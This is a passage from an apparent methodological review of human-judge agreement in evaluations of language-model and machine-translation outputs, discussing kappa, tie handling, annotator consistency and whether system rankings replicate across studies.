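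*STATe-of-Thoughts* offers a different defence. Participants agreed on 56.0% of judgments, but an automated judge matched the human majority on 72.0% of the 50 pairs. This is some evidence that the pairs were not all toss-ups, because no program could expect to match more than half of a set of random majorities. With only 50 pairs, though, the true match rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. The match is also better evidence for the automated judge than for any ranking of systems.

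More often, papers attribute modest agreement to the subjectivity of the task, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* do. That explanation may be right, but inattentive judges could produce the same kappa.

### Similar systems, lower agreement

Hwang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about similar systems. They hired five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, to compare reports by six AI systems on computer-science questions. An expert spent 45 to 50 minutes reading three reports on the same question and awarding gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of medals gives three pairwise comparisons, so 200 questions produced 600. Two experts judged each comparison and agreed 55.0% of the time.

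Agreement rose to 73.1% when the analysis included only the systems that the experts ranked first and last overall. For the top two systems, it was 55.3%. It was 64.1% for three systems spaced widely in the ranking and 57.0% for the three best. Since the panel was the same throughout, the choice of systems is the obvious explanation for these differences. However, six systems make 15 pairs, so each pair had only about 40 comparisons. The first two percentages therefore have standard errors of 7 or 8 points each, and the gap between them could partly be due to chance.

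When one system is better than another, raw agreement can rise without raising kappa, because "A or B" coding treats a general preference for one system as chance agreement. With ratings, systems that differ more raise the coefficient, because differences between items make up a larger share of the variation. In *LogiStory* (2026), 30 annotators rated picture stories made by eight methods, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.60 for aesthetic appeal to 0.82 for narrative causality. When the researchers kept only four methods that differed more from one another, alpha ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. They attributed the original 0.60 to some methods producing pictures that looked alike.

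In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), five people rated the tension in six stories, with a reliability of 0.682 for one rater and 0.915 for the average of all five. The researchers had chosen the stories to cover the whole range of tension, and they caution that the high reliability applies to that selection, not to stories in general.

Lv and colleagues did the reverse. They discarded weak reports before the experts saw them and kept the best two for each question, because an obvious winner would have taught their model little. Their kappa of 0.428 is therefore more impressive than the same figure would be on unfiltered reports. (They also treat the experts' raw agreement of 71.4% as a ceiling for models trained on the votes, although a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other.)

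Machine translation researchers faced the same questions long before chatbots. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the 2010 results of an annual translation competition, the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT). Judges ranked five translations of a sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. The organisers hid human translations among the machine output to detect judges who clicked at random. Judges ranked the human translation at least as high as its competitor in 96% of comparisons, so those comparisons were easy to agree on. Excluding them lowered kappa between judges from 0.487 to 0.439.

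Reasonable agreement between judges did not produce a clear winner when two systems were close. CU-Bojar led CU-Tecto in the official scores, 65.6% to 60.1%, but in the 81 rankings that included both, CU-Tecto won 37 to 29, with 15 ties. Bojar and colleagues then had six people, including the main author of each system, compare the two blind on the 63 sentences in those rankings. Fleiss' kappa was 0.394, well above the values near 0.1 in other studies, but CU-Bojar got 125 votes and CU-Tecto 118, with 135 for "both fine" or "both wrong". Each author slightly preferred his own system's output without knowing which it was.

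Hwang and colleagues also measured how well an automated judge reproduced the experts' results, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite. Tau was 0.40 for the ranking of systems and 0.25 for individual comparisons. The higher figure suggests that averaging helps, but the evidence is weak because there were only six systems. In the published overall rankings, the automated judge and the experts put 11 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order, and a random ranking would match the experts on at least that many pairs about 14% of the time.

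When the researchers left out Elicit, a research assistant that the program ranked second and the experts ranked fifth, the system-level correlation rose to 0.70. They suspect their reformatting of Elicit's reports made the experts like them less. All of these correlations compare a program with people, so they don't show whether another five experts would have produced the same ranking.

### Long sentences and discarded items

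Items can be hard to judge for reasons unrelated to how close the systems are, such as length. In the WMT data, excluding the human translations, kappa reached 0.4 only for sentences of up to ten words, and the median sentence had 20. Bojar and colleagues recommended showing judges fewer translations at once or splitting long sentences into parts.

Faulty items also cause disagreement. Judges in the competition could see human reference translations, one of which mistranslated "FCC awarded a tunnel" to say that FCC was awarded the tunnel. Two systems translated the original correctly. Three of the six people in the follow-up marked both translations as fine because they matched the original. The other three marked both as wrong because they didn't match the reference.

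Dropping contested items can make agreement look much better. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.151 for people's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how persuasive an image was for a given message. Alpha rose to 0.292 when the researchers converted the ratings to yes-or-no votes, adjusting for how each person used the scale. It rose to 0.500 when they then kept only the items on which at least 75% of the votes agreed.

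The first step removes a real difference between judges, since some people give high numbers to everything. The second step would raise agreement even if the votes were random. If four people each flip a coin for every item and we keep only the items with at least three matching votes, kappa on those items is 0.20. Such a filter may be useful for building a training set, but an agreement figure calculated afterwards can't show that the judges were reliable.

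### What to do with a tie

Fleiss' kappa counts every disagreement equally, so two judges who vote "tie" and "A" lower it as much as two who vote "B" and "A". In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, kappa was 0.52, while an alpha that placed ties halfway between the two systems was 0.59 for the same votes.

The 55.0% from Hwang and colleagues counts a tie against a preference as a full disagreement. They report that agreement rises to 82.9% if these one-sided ties get half credit. That can't be quite right, because even half credit for every disagreement would give only 77.5%. Full credit would fit, and would mean that one-sided ties made up 27.9% of the comparisons and that the experts chose opposite winners in only 17.1%. If the experts also used ties independently of each other, chance agreement was about 37% and kappa about 0.28, compared with 0.10 for 55% agreement in a forced choice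 between evenly matched systems.

Ties also complicate comparisons between human and automated judges. The automated judge in *ReFigBench* chose the same side as the human in 72.4% of cases where the human had a preference. When ties counted as a third answer, agreement was at most 52.6%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.28. People often said "tie", but the program's numerical scores were rarely equal, so the researchers had to decide how small a difference should count as a tie.

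How ties are counted can change which system wins. WMT's official score was the share of comparisons that a system won or tied, and by this measure CU-Bojar beat the commercial system PC-Trans.

| Scoring rule | CU-Bojar | PC-Trans |
|---|---|---|
| Ties count as wins (official) | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| Ties count as losses | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| Ties count as half a win | 55.3% | 55.8% |
| Ties dropped | 56.7% | 56.6% |

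The official rule favoured CU-Bojar because it tied in about a fifth of its comparisons, while PC-Trans tied in about an eighth. Bojar and colleagues note that several similar systems in one competition will often tie with each other and all benefit. They recommend dropping ties, which leaves these two systems almost equal. Each system had about 1,500 comparisons, so the reversal between the first two rows is much more than sampling noise.

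### The same votes, a different coefficient

The WMT organisers assumed that a win, a loss and a tie were equally likely by chance, which makes chance agreement one third. But only 16.8% of the comparisons were ties. Using the observed frequencies raises chance agreement to 37.4% and lowers kappa from 0.487 to 0.454. Excluding the human translations as well lowers it to 0.403. Together, these two analysis choices reduce kappa by 0.08.

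Pooling different questions can have a much larger effect. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, asked five experts to score 30 answers from ChatInvent, an AI assistant for chemists at AstraZeneca. All the answers came from one system, so this was not a preference study. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for the completeness of the answers, but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevancy, structural clarity and whether the assistant had stayed within its scope. Pooling all four criteria gave a kappa of 0.54.

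Granqvist and colleagues explain that the pooled figure is higher than the average of the four because it counts differences between the criteria as differences between items. Suppose judges answer two yes-or-no questions at random, saying yes 90% of the time to "Is it clear?" and 30% of the time to "Is it complete?". Kappa is zero for each question. When the questions are pooled, the average share of yes answers is 0.6 with a variance of 0.09, so kappa is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375, even though the judges agree only that answers are more often clear than complete.

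A paper may also report the reliability of averages instead of individual judgments. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, paid 46 annotators to grade how relevant documents were to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 4. Krippendorff's alpha for a single grade was 0.571. The average of at least three grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.802, almost exactly what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

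Schmidt and colleagues also inferred from each annotator's grades which of two lists of documents that person preferred. These preferences had a raw agreement of 72.1% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421. The same grades therefore yield agreement figures of 0.42 for choices between lists, 0.57 for single grades and 0.80 for averages. When annotators judged whether a document fully answered the query, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. The two differ largely because only 11.8% of the answers were yes.

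### What the judges contribute

Judges don't always agree with themselves. In the WMT competition, some judges saw the same comparison twice. Averaged over eight language pairs, kappa was 0.494 between judges and 0.654 between a judge's first and second answers. If the two answers were independent, about two thirds of the shortfall from perfect agreement came from judges' own inconsistency, and the other third from lasting differences between judges. One judge twice gave different ranks to two identical translations.

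Some lasting differences between judges come from how they read the instructions. The experts who assessed ChatInvent worked from written definitions, but one marked a single answer out of 30 as falling below its intended scope, and another marked 13. The form of the question also affects agreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, five annotators had a kappa of 0.373 when they compared images directly, and 0.306 for the same 612 pairs when the researchers inferred the preferences from separate ratings.

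People can also read a question the same way but care about different things. Hwang and colleagues had experts rate reports on the four criteria the automated judge used and then give an overall preference. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another put much more weight on whether the citations supported the claims. These patterns are plausible but uncertain, since they come from about 30 comparisons per expert.

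The ratings on each criterion also helped explain why the automated judge disagreed with people. Its score for coverage of the necessary points matched the experts' overall preference in 25.0% of 60 comparisons, but matched their ratings of coverage in 58.3%. Agreement for the overall score hardly changed, from 65.0% to 66.7%. So an overall preference is a poor test of whether a program measures coverage well, even if it is a fair test of the program's total score.

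More expertise did not clearly raise agreement. The program's overall score matched the experts' preferences 57.3% of the time on questions they had written about their own research (75 comparisons) and 65.0% of the time on questions they had picked from a list (60 comparisons). With so few comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Agreement depends on how consistent each judge is, how the judges read the criteria and what they prioritize. But agreement among the same people can change just as much with how close the systems are, which items remain in the study and which formula the analyst uses. To blame the judges for a kappa of 0.1, we would need to see how they do on the same items with the same formula, for example when they answer a second time.

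## Studies of the judges: mistakes, hard choices or different tastes

Judges may disagree because some answer carelessly, because the two outputs are almost equally good, or because people want different things. Most studies probably contain some of each. A win rate of 60% means something different in each case, so it helps to know which cause dominates.

If some judges click without reading, and the software shuffles which side each system's output appears on, their votes are random. When attentive judges prefer A 60% of the time and 30% of the votes are careless, A gets 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%, or 57%. The preference margin, which is the win rate minus one half, falls from 10 points to 7. In general, if a share e of the votes is random, the margin is 1 − e times what it would be with no random votes. The preferred system still leads, but it takes more votes to show it. Kappa falls faster,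 by a factor of (1 − e)² for evenly matched systems, because two judges agree beyond chance only when both pay attention. With 30% careless votes, kappa loses about half its value.

Near-equal outputs also bring the win rate close to 50%, but in that case the result is correct. If A is clearly better on 20% of the prompts and nobody can tell the outputs apart on the rest, A will win 60% of the votes. More careful judges would not change that figure, though different prompts might.

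When judges' tastes differ, the preference result describes the particular group of judges. If 60% of them like thorough answers and 40% like short ones, the panel would favor the more thorough system. A panel with the opposite mix would favor the other system by the same margin, and neither panel would be wrong.

### The same 60% from two different panels

Suppose two panels of 100 judges compare the same pair of outputs. In the first panel, every judge finds the choice hard and picks A with a probability of 60%. In the second, 60 judges always pick A and 40 always pick B. Both panels give A about 60% of their votes. Two judges from the first panel agree 52% of the time, and two from the second agree 51.5% of the time (slightly less because no judge is paired with themselves). Kappa therefore can't be used to distinguish the panels, but asking everyone again can. Judges in the first panel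 will repeat their own answer 52% of the time, and judges in the second will always repeat theirs.

If the second panel's tastes apply to every prompt, they are an extreme case of the personal leans described earlier, and they will also be visible in each judge's own win rate. With ten such judges and 100 prompts each, the standard error of the win rate is 15 points, compared with 1.5 points for judges like those on the first panel.

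Self-agreement, the rate at which judges give the same answer when they judge the same item again, separates two sources of disagreement. Inconsistency accounts for the gap between self-agreement and 100%, while lasting differences between people account for the gap between self-agreement and the agreement of different judges. This assumes that judges don't remember their first answers, since memory would make them look more consistent than they are.

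### Asking the same judge twice

Researchers rarely check whether judges give the same answer when they see an item again. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found 56 papers that reported this self-agreement in an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers. Over half of the 56 were about machine translation. Most repeated the items within a single session, when people may still remember their answers.

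The same researchers then had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts on each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and repeat the labeling two weeks later. Workers gave the same label as before 74.2% of the time, while two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. By the split above, about three quarters of the disagreement came from workers being inconsistent with themselves. However, the researchers had picked texts that divided earlier annotators, and none of the tasks involved choosing between outputs.

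*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more direct test. People compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days, judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample was very small, and the difference between those two rates could be chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change. Still, 68% is low for people judging answers to their own questions, especially as the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences.

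Ignoring ties, a judge who repeats a choice 68% of the time picks their usual favourite about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two such judges with identical tastes would also agree 68% of the time, which is a kappa of only 0.36 in an evenly split forced choice. If a study with similar judges reported a kappa of 0.1, or 55% agreement, inconsistency would explain 32 of the 45 percentage points of disagreement, and lasting differences in taste would explain the other 13. Inconsistency's share would be close to the two-thirds found in the WMT translation data.

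Judges can be much more consistent on other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating changed by more than one point.

Ratings of quality and harm can vary much more. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched two existing data sets for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, the two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 cases. One person gave a chatbot's routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests differed only in wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to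 a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which the same person rated an identical reply twice. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real preference to report, as with the greeting. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot and might weigh things differently next time. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. These proportions apply only to ratings that changed by 15 points or more, so they don't show how often people lack a preference.

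### Were they careless or undecided?

A judge who changes an answer may have been careless or faced a hard choice. Attention checks give a rough idea of how common carelessness is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments, or 16%, for failed checks, incomplete pairs or other odd behaviour. If those had all been coin flips and been kept, they would have lowered a kappa of 0.5 to about 0.35. To lower it to 0.1, 55% of the judgments would have to be random. That much carelessness is possible in a badly run study, but it would be a good reason to discard the whole study.

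Some people pass attention checks and still skim. *Tracing How Annotators Think* observed reading more closely by tracking mouse movements in software that blurred the text until participants moved the mouse over it. Each of the 300 participants judged ten pairs of chatbot replies, and three people judged each pair. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.25.

People who disagreed uncovered almost the same share of the words as people who agreed (57% against 58%) and read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two replies, which looks like indecision, though re-reading in general was more common among people who agreed. Overall, the results point to hard choices more than haste or carelessness, but the differences are small and the blurred text may have made people more careful than usual.

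Participants skipped an average of 22 words in the reply they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. A flaw or a good idea in the last paragraph of a long answer may therefore have little effect on the vote.

A tie button can show whether judges found the outputs close. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared AI-generated research ideas. Two people gave the same answer 44% of the time and chose opposite winners 10% of the time, so in most disagreements one person picked a winner and the other chose a tie. Random answers could produce similar figures. If half of all answers were ties and the rest were evenly split, two people answering at random would match 37.5% of the time and choose opposite winners 12.5% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence of any shared preference, though they fit outputs that were hard to tell apart.

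### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, make the strongest case that judges disagree because their tastes differ. They studied two datasets, which together contain more than 20,000 pairs of chatbot replies. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each reply, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, people preferred different replies and at least one person had more than a slight preference. The researchers read a sample of these pairs and assigned one or more reasons to each disagreement.

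| Reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt that allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Taste very likely plays some part, but their method can't establish how large that part is.

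The researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement from the replies, without asking the judges or testing them again. Most pairs of replies differ in length, including pairs on which everyone agrees, so a difference in length may not be why judges disagreed. The selection also left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, where hard choices should be most common. To check the categories, three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each set, and agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6.

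Even with a retest, it is difficult to tell why people disagree. *Consistency is Key* predicted that texts would be matters of opinion if people disagreed with each other but were each consistent, and ambiguous if people also contradicted themselves. Two specialists then labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no clear relation to the agreement figures, and the specialists' own kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47.

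The causes also overlap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, gives the example of ambiguous language that people from different groups read in systematically different ways. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both give consistent answers on a retest. Their disagreement looks like a difference in taste, but clearer instructions might reduce it.

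In PluriHarms, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or nothing about which annotators were inconsistent, so researchers can't rely on these traits to recruit more consistent judges. This result is only about consistency, so people from different backgrounds could still have different tastes.

### Mistakes that judges share

Random mistakes pull a win rate toward 50%, but mistakes that favour one kind of output can push it in the wrong direction. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. Other groups rated the answers for overall quality and for assertiveness, and the two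 ratings had a correlation of 0.68.

Inattention doesn't explain this well. In a companion experiment, crowdworkers sometimes saw an answer to a different question, and they rated it lower than the proper answer more than 97% of the time. Judges who all trust a confident tone will agree with each other more, so a high kappa doesn't rule out this kind of error.

The models in that work, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, are out of date, and Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertiveness raised the ratings or good answers sounded more assertive. In a later study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), response length had the strongest association with people's ratings, at 5.6 points per standard deviation after allowing for the prompt, the model and the position on the screen. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with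 ratings 2.1 points lower. All the measured features together, including the model and position, explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings within a conversation. People don't reward every superficial feature, though. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), they preferred sycophantic responses about half the time, while automated judges preferred them 75% to 85% of the time.

Inconsistent judges may also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the other half, and removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the rating gap could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything at 95 or 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, researchers have reason to check how a result changes before discarding inconsistent judges,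 because doing so may also change which opinions are represented.

### Is high agreement the wrong goal?

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, argue that researchers who judge language should stop treating high agreement as an ideal. The three improved their guidelines for rating reading-comprehension questions over several rounds, but some disagreements remained. Some British judges found "in what city" unnatural and wanted "which". A scrambled question about a Time Lord's incarnations made sense only to people who knew *Doctor Who*. In the last round, agreement among seven judges was below 0.67 on every criterion and as low as 0.11.

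They argue that people use and understand language differently, and that if guidelines were strict enough to remove these differences, text that fits the guidelines would score higher than text that people find natural. They suggest setting an expected range of agreement for each task, so that a figure above the range would be suspicious too.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells a story about UCLA researchers who classified violence on television. The researchers worked hard to reach agreement and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

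The claim that such disagreement is "ineliminable" is much less secure. The final round had only ten questions, and some of the disagreements were oversights, as when judges failed to notice that "Palace of the Four Winds" had become "Four Windows". Godwin and Piwek (2016), in *Collecting Reliable Human Judgements on Machine-Generated Language*, had already raised agreement on a similar task, to 0.94 on one of five criteria, by letting three annotators discuss and revise the guidelines over three rounds. Amidei and colleagues answer that a small group can talk itself into agreement that another group would not share. That is a fair objection, and a second group could test it. *RankME* (2018) also contains evidence that better experimental design makes ratings more reliable, so taste can't be the whole explanation.

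Researchers have used similar reasoning to defend kappas as low as those in preference studies. In *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators chose which of eight emotions lay behind indirect remarks such as "I'm fine". Kappas ranged from 0.06 to 0.25, and the researchers call the disagreement informative. They have a point, since all three annotators chose the same emotion in 14% of the scenarios, while random answers spread evenly over the eight would all match in under 2%. But low agreement alone can't show that the differing answers were thoughtful alternative readings.

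A better test is whether each judge is consistent, which Amidei and colleagues write is the least to expect if the answers represent that person's preferences. The retests above suggest that judges often fall well short of this. Much of the disagreement in those data was between answers from the same person, which differences in taste between people can't explain.

The usual reply to Amidei, Piwek and Willis's argument is that nobody can check a result without some evidence of reliability. They accept this in a second paper, *Agreement is overrated* (2019). They surveyed 135 papers that used human judges to evaluate computer-generated language, found that only 24 reported agreement, and wrote that there is no solid reason to accept conclusions without a reliability study. They propose reporting correlation alongside agreement, to recognise judges who differ in strictness but rank things alike.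 In one of their examples, three experts scored 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Kappa was 0.52, but gamma, a correlation coefficient, was 0.98, because one expert was consistently more generous than another but put the descriptions in nearly the same order.

However, gamma can overstate how well judges agree. It counts only pairs of items to which each judge gave two different scores, and compares how many of those pairs the judges put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. Suppose two judges mark ten sentences as fluent or not. One approves nine, the other approves four of those nine, and both reject the tenth. They agree on half of the sentences and Fleiss' kappa is −0.10, but gamma is 1, its maximum, because every pair it counts consists of the tenth sentence and one of the four that both judges approved.

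Correlation helps even less with forced choices between two outputs, where a judge can't be strict or generous. If two judges each choose left and right equally often, the ordinary correlation between their votes equals kappa. Gamma is only 0.20 when kappa is 0.1.

The demand for reliability is reasonable, but it should apply to the result that researchers report. If they publish a label for each item, other judges should be able to reproduce them. If they report that 58% of votes favoured system A, a second panel from the same population should also give A about 58% of its votes.

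## Repeated evaluations: when system rankings hold despite disagreement

Researchers can test a ranking by repeating the study with new judges, though the winner may change even if nobody makes a mistake. In the earlier example with 200 items, three judges per item and a kappa of 0.1, the standard error of the win rate was 2.2 points. If system A's true win rate is 58%, A will almost always win both the original study and the repeat. If it is 52%, B has nearly a one in five chance of winning each study, and the two studies will have different winners about 30% of the time.

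A successful repeat shows that a result is stable, but not that the winner is better in the sense the researchers intended. Judges who overlook factual errors in confident answers will probably reproduce each other's ranking, but a panel of experts might overturn it. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), for example, two language models judged 23 pairs of systems for which human votes had produced a clear winner. Each model agreed with the human votes on 22 pairs, and both got the same pair wrong, so comparing the two models would not have exposed the mistake.

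### Translators who disagree on documents but agree on systems

For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments, most of them single sentences. Fifteen English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems (counting one human translation in each group) translated the same 181 documents. Each output received ratings from three professional translators, drawn from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese.

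The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They marked the errors in one translation at a time, rather than choosing between outputs, and classified each error by type and as major or minor. A formula then converted the marks into a score.

When two translators' rankings of the systems came from a single document, Kendall's tau between them averaged only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. When the rankings came from all the documents that both had rated, it was 0.69 and 0.85. If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.29 means that two translators put about 65% of the system pairs in the same order, and 0.85 means that they did so for over 90%. (These coefficients compare rankings and are not kappas.)

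The Chinese group agreed less than the German group on single documents but more overall. Riley and colleagues infer that its members had similar views of the systems but varied more from document to document. Averaging over more documents probably also raised the group's overall agreement, since two translators in the Chinese group who had any documents in common shared about 90, while two in the German group shared between 25 and 52.

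To compare study designs, the researchers defined Stable Ranking Probability. Suppose someone runs a study twice with the same design. The second run confirms the first if every system that was significantly better than another in the first run also scores better in the second, whether or not the second difference is significant. Then

SRP = [ordered pairs of studies in which the second confirms the first] / [all ordered pairs of studies]

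This standard is strict because a single reversal among dozens of significant differences counts as a failure. The researchers wanted it strict because many of the systems were far apart in quality, and ordinary correlations were high under almost any design. A study with no significant differences is confirmed automatically, but that hardly matters in data with such large gaps.

The studies were simulations, usually 250 per design, that drew ratings from the existing data. Each output had only three ratings, so two simulated studies often shared some of them. The results are therefore useful for comparing designs, but studies with entirely new ratings would probably be less stable.

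The largest gain came from having the same translator rate every system's output for a given document, so that a harsh translator lowered all the systems' scores together. For German, this roughly doubled the probability compared with assigning outputs freely. Giving each translator equal numbers of outputs from every system, but from different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less. A side-by-side preference study automatically has the benefit of a shared rater for the two systems being compared.

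German rankings were more stable when all translators did equal shares of the work, but Chinese rankings were more stable when a few did most of it. Riley and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to excessive noise in the ratings of individual documents and still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training. Equal shares are sensible if the ranking is supposed to represent more than one or two people, but only the German data support the recommendation.

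The researchers also tried adjusting for harshness by subtracting each translator's mean score and dividing by their standard deviation. This helped most when translators had very unequal workloads or when the outputs for one document were split among different translators. The gain was often small in a well-designed study.

Finally, they found that one rating on each of n documents consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of n/2 documents. This fits the variance formula for win rates, in which a second vote on the same item adds less information than a vote on a new one. The result does not mean that one judge is enough for a whole study, and researchers dispute how far the advice to collect one rating per output applies outside translation.

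This is a favourable case because the judges were professionals who do this work regularly, they could point to specific errors, and the systems' average error scores for German ranged from 0.81 to 2.96.

*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) reports a more realistic test with similar data, because it compares groups of translators with no members in common. It takes one group's MQM scores as the reference and checks how well other groups match them. When ranking systems, other MQM groups scored between 81% and 96% on a measure that gives partial credit when the evidence is uncertain. When ranking two translations of the same segment, they matched the reference only 47% to 61% of the time. Agreement on systems sometimes depended on how the translations were rated. In one German data set, the two other MQM groups scored 93% and 94%,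 but a group that rated translations directly on a scale scored only 67%.

### When no order fits all the votes

Pairwise votes can contradict each other within a single study, with system A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. In *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, Lopez (2012) examined 25 sets of votes from the 2010 and 2011 WMT translation competitions and found such cycles in 16. Eight of the nine sets without a cycle had only two to eight systems.

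Lopez proposed choosing the order that overrules the fewest votes. Suppose A beats B by three votes, B beats C by two, and C beats A by one. The order A, B, C overrules only C's one-vote lead over A, while C, A, B overrules two votes and B, C, A overrules three. Computer scientists call finding this order the minimum feedback arc set problem. It is very hard in general, but a simple program solved all 25 cases in a few minutes.

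Across all the sets, this method overruled 396 votes, compared with 1,140 for WMT's official formula and 979 for the formula that Bojar and colleagues had recommended. But the method is designed to minimise this number, so its low total doesn't show that its rankings are more repeatable.

The choice of formula can decide which system wins, as it did for CU-Bojar and PC-Trans in 2010. In one set of 2011 votes on translations between English and Czech, a system called CU-Marecek beat every other system head to head, but the official formula put it third.

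Cycles can appear in the results even when no one has circular preferences. In the 2010 French–English votes, which covered 24 systems, even the best order contradicted 61 votes. But each pair of systems received only about 28 votes. With so few, a system that people prefer 55% of the time will get fewer votes than its rival in nearly a quarter of comparisons. Lopez suggests that researchers reconsider publishing complete rankings, since the evidence for them may be insufficient or contradictory. A fairer test is whether a repeated evaluation preserves the clear differences, which Stable Ranking Probability measures.

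### A crowd repeats the experts' evaluation

In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues repeated the 2012 WMT evaluation for Spanish–English and English–Spanish. The original judges were mostly experts, often researchers with a system in the competition. Agreement among WMT judges was low, with kappas of 0.40 in 2011, 0.33 in 2012, 0.26 in 2013 and 0.37 in 2014.

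The repeat used crowdworkers, who saw one translation at a time instead of ranking five. Some used a 100-point slider to rate how well it expressed the meaning of a reference translation, and others rated its fluency. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations and discarded the work of anyone who didn't reliably rate them lower. This removed 27% to 65% of the batches, depending on the task.

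The order of the systems was similar despite the new judges and the new question. One significant difference from the original Spanish–English results disappeared, and the crowd found the system that had originally lost more fluent. Three differences from the English–Spanish results also disappeared. With the same number of judgments as the official results, the new method found significant differences between 46 of the 66 pairs of Spanish–English systems, compared with 13 before. The low kappa in 2012 therefore did not make the ranking meaningless, but many of its finer distinctions were uncertain.

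Crowd ratings of chatbots can be just as stable. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), workers rated the systems after talking to them about topics of their own choice. In a repeat of the experiment, the systems' overall scores correlated with the first results at 0.969. The correlation was above 0.94 for almost every criterion, but only a little over 0.7 for how robotic a system seemed.

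### Reproductions of published evaluations

Translation researchers repeat their evaluations unusually often. For other kinds of text, the best evidence comes from ReproHum, a project in which laboratories repeat published human evaluations, and ReproNLP, the series of shared tasks that reports the results. But Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, found that just 13% of the papers they considered met their conditions for a repeat, such as being easy enough to carry out.

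The table covers 12 experiments from *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025). Where two laboratories repeated an experiment, the table includes both results.

| What people judged | Systems | Items per system | Judges | System pairs in the original order |
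|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept in paraphrases (2021 paper) | 4 | 300 | 120 | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 |
| Meaning kept in paraphrases (2022 paper) | 4 | 450 | 180 | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 |
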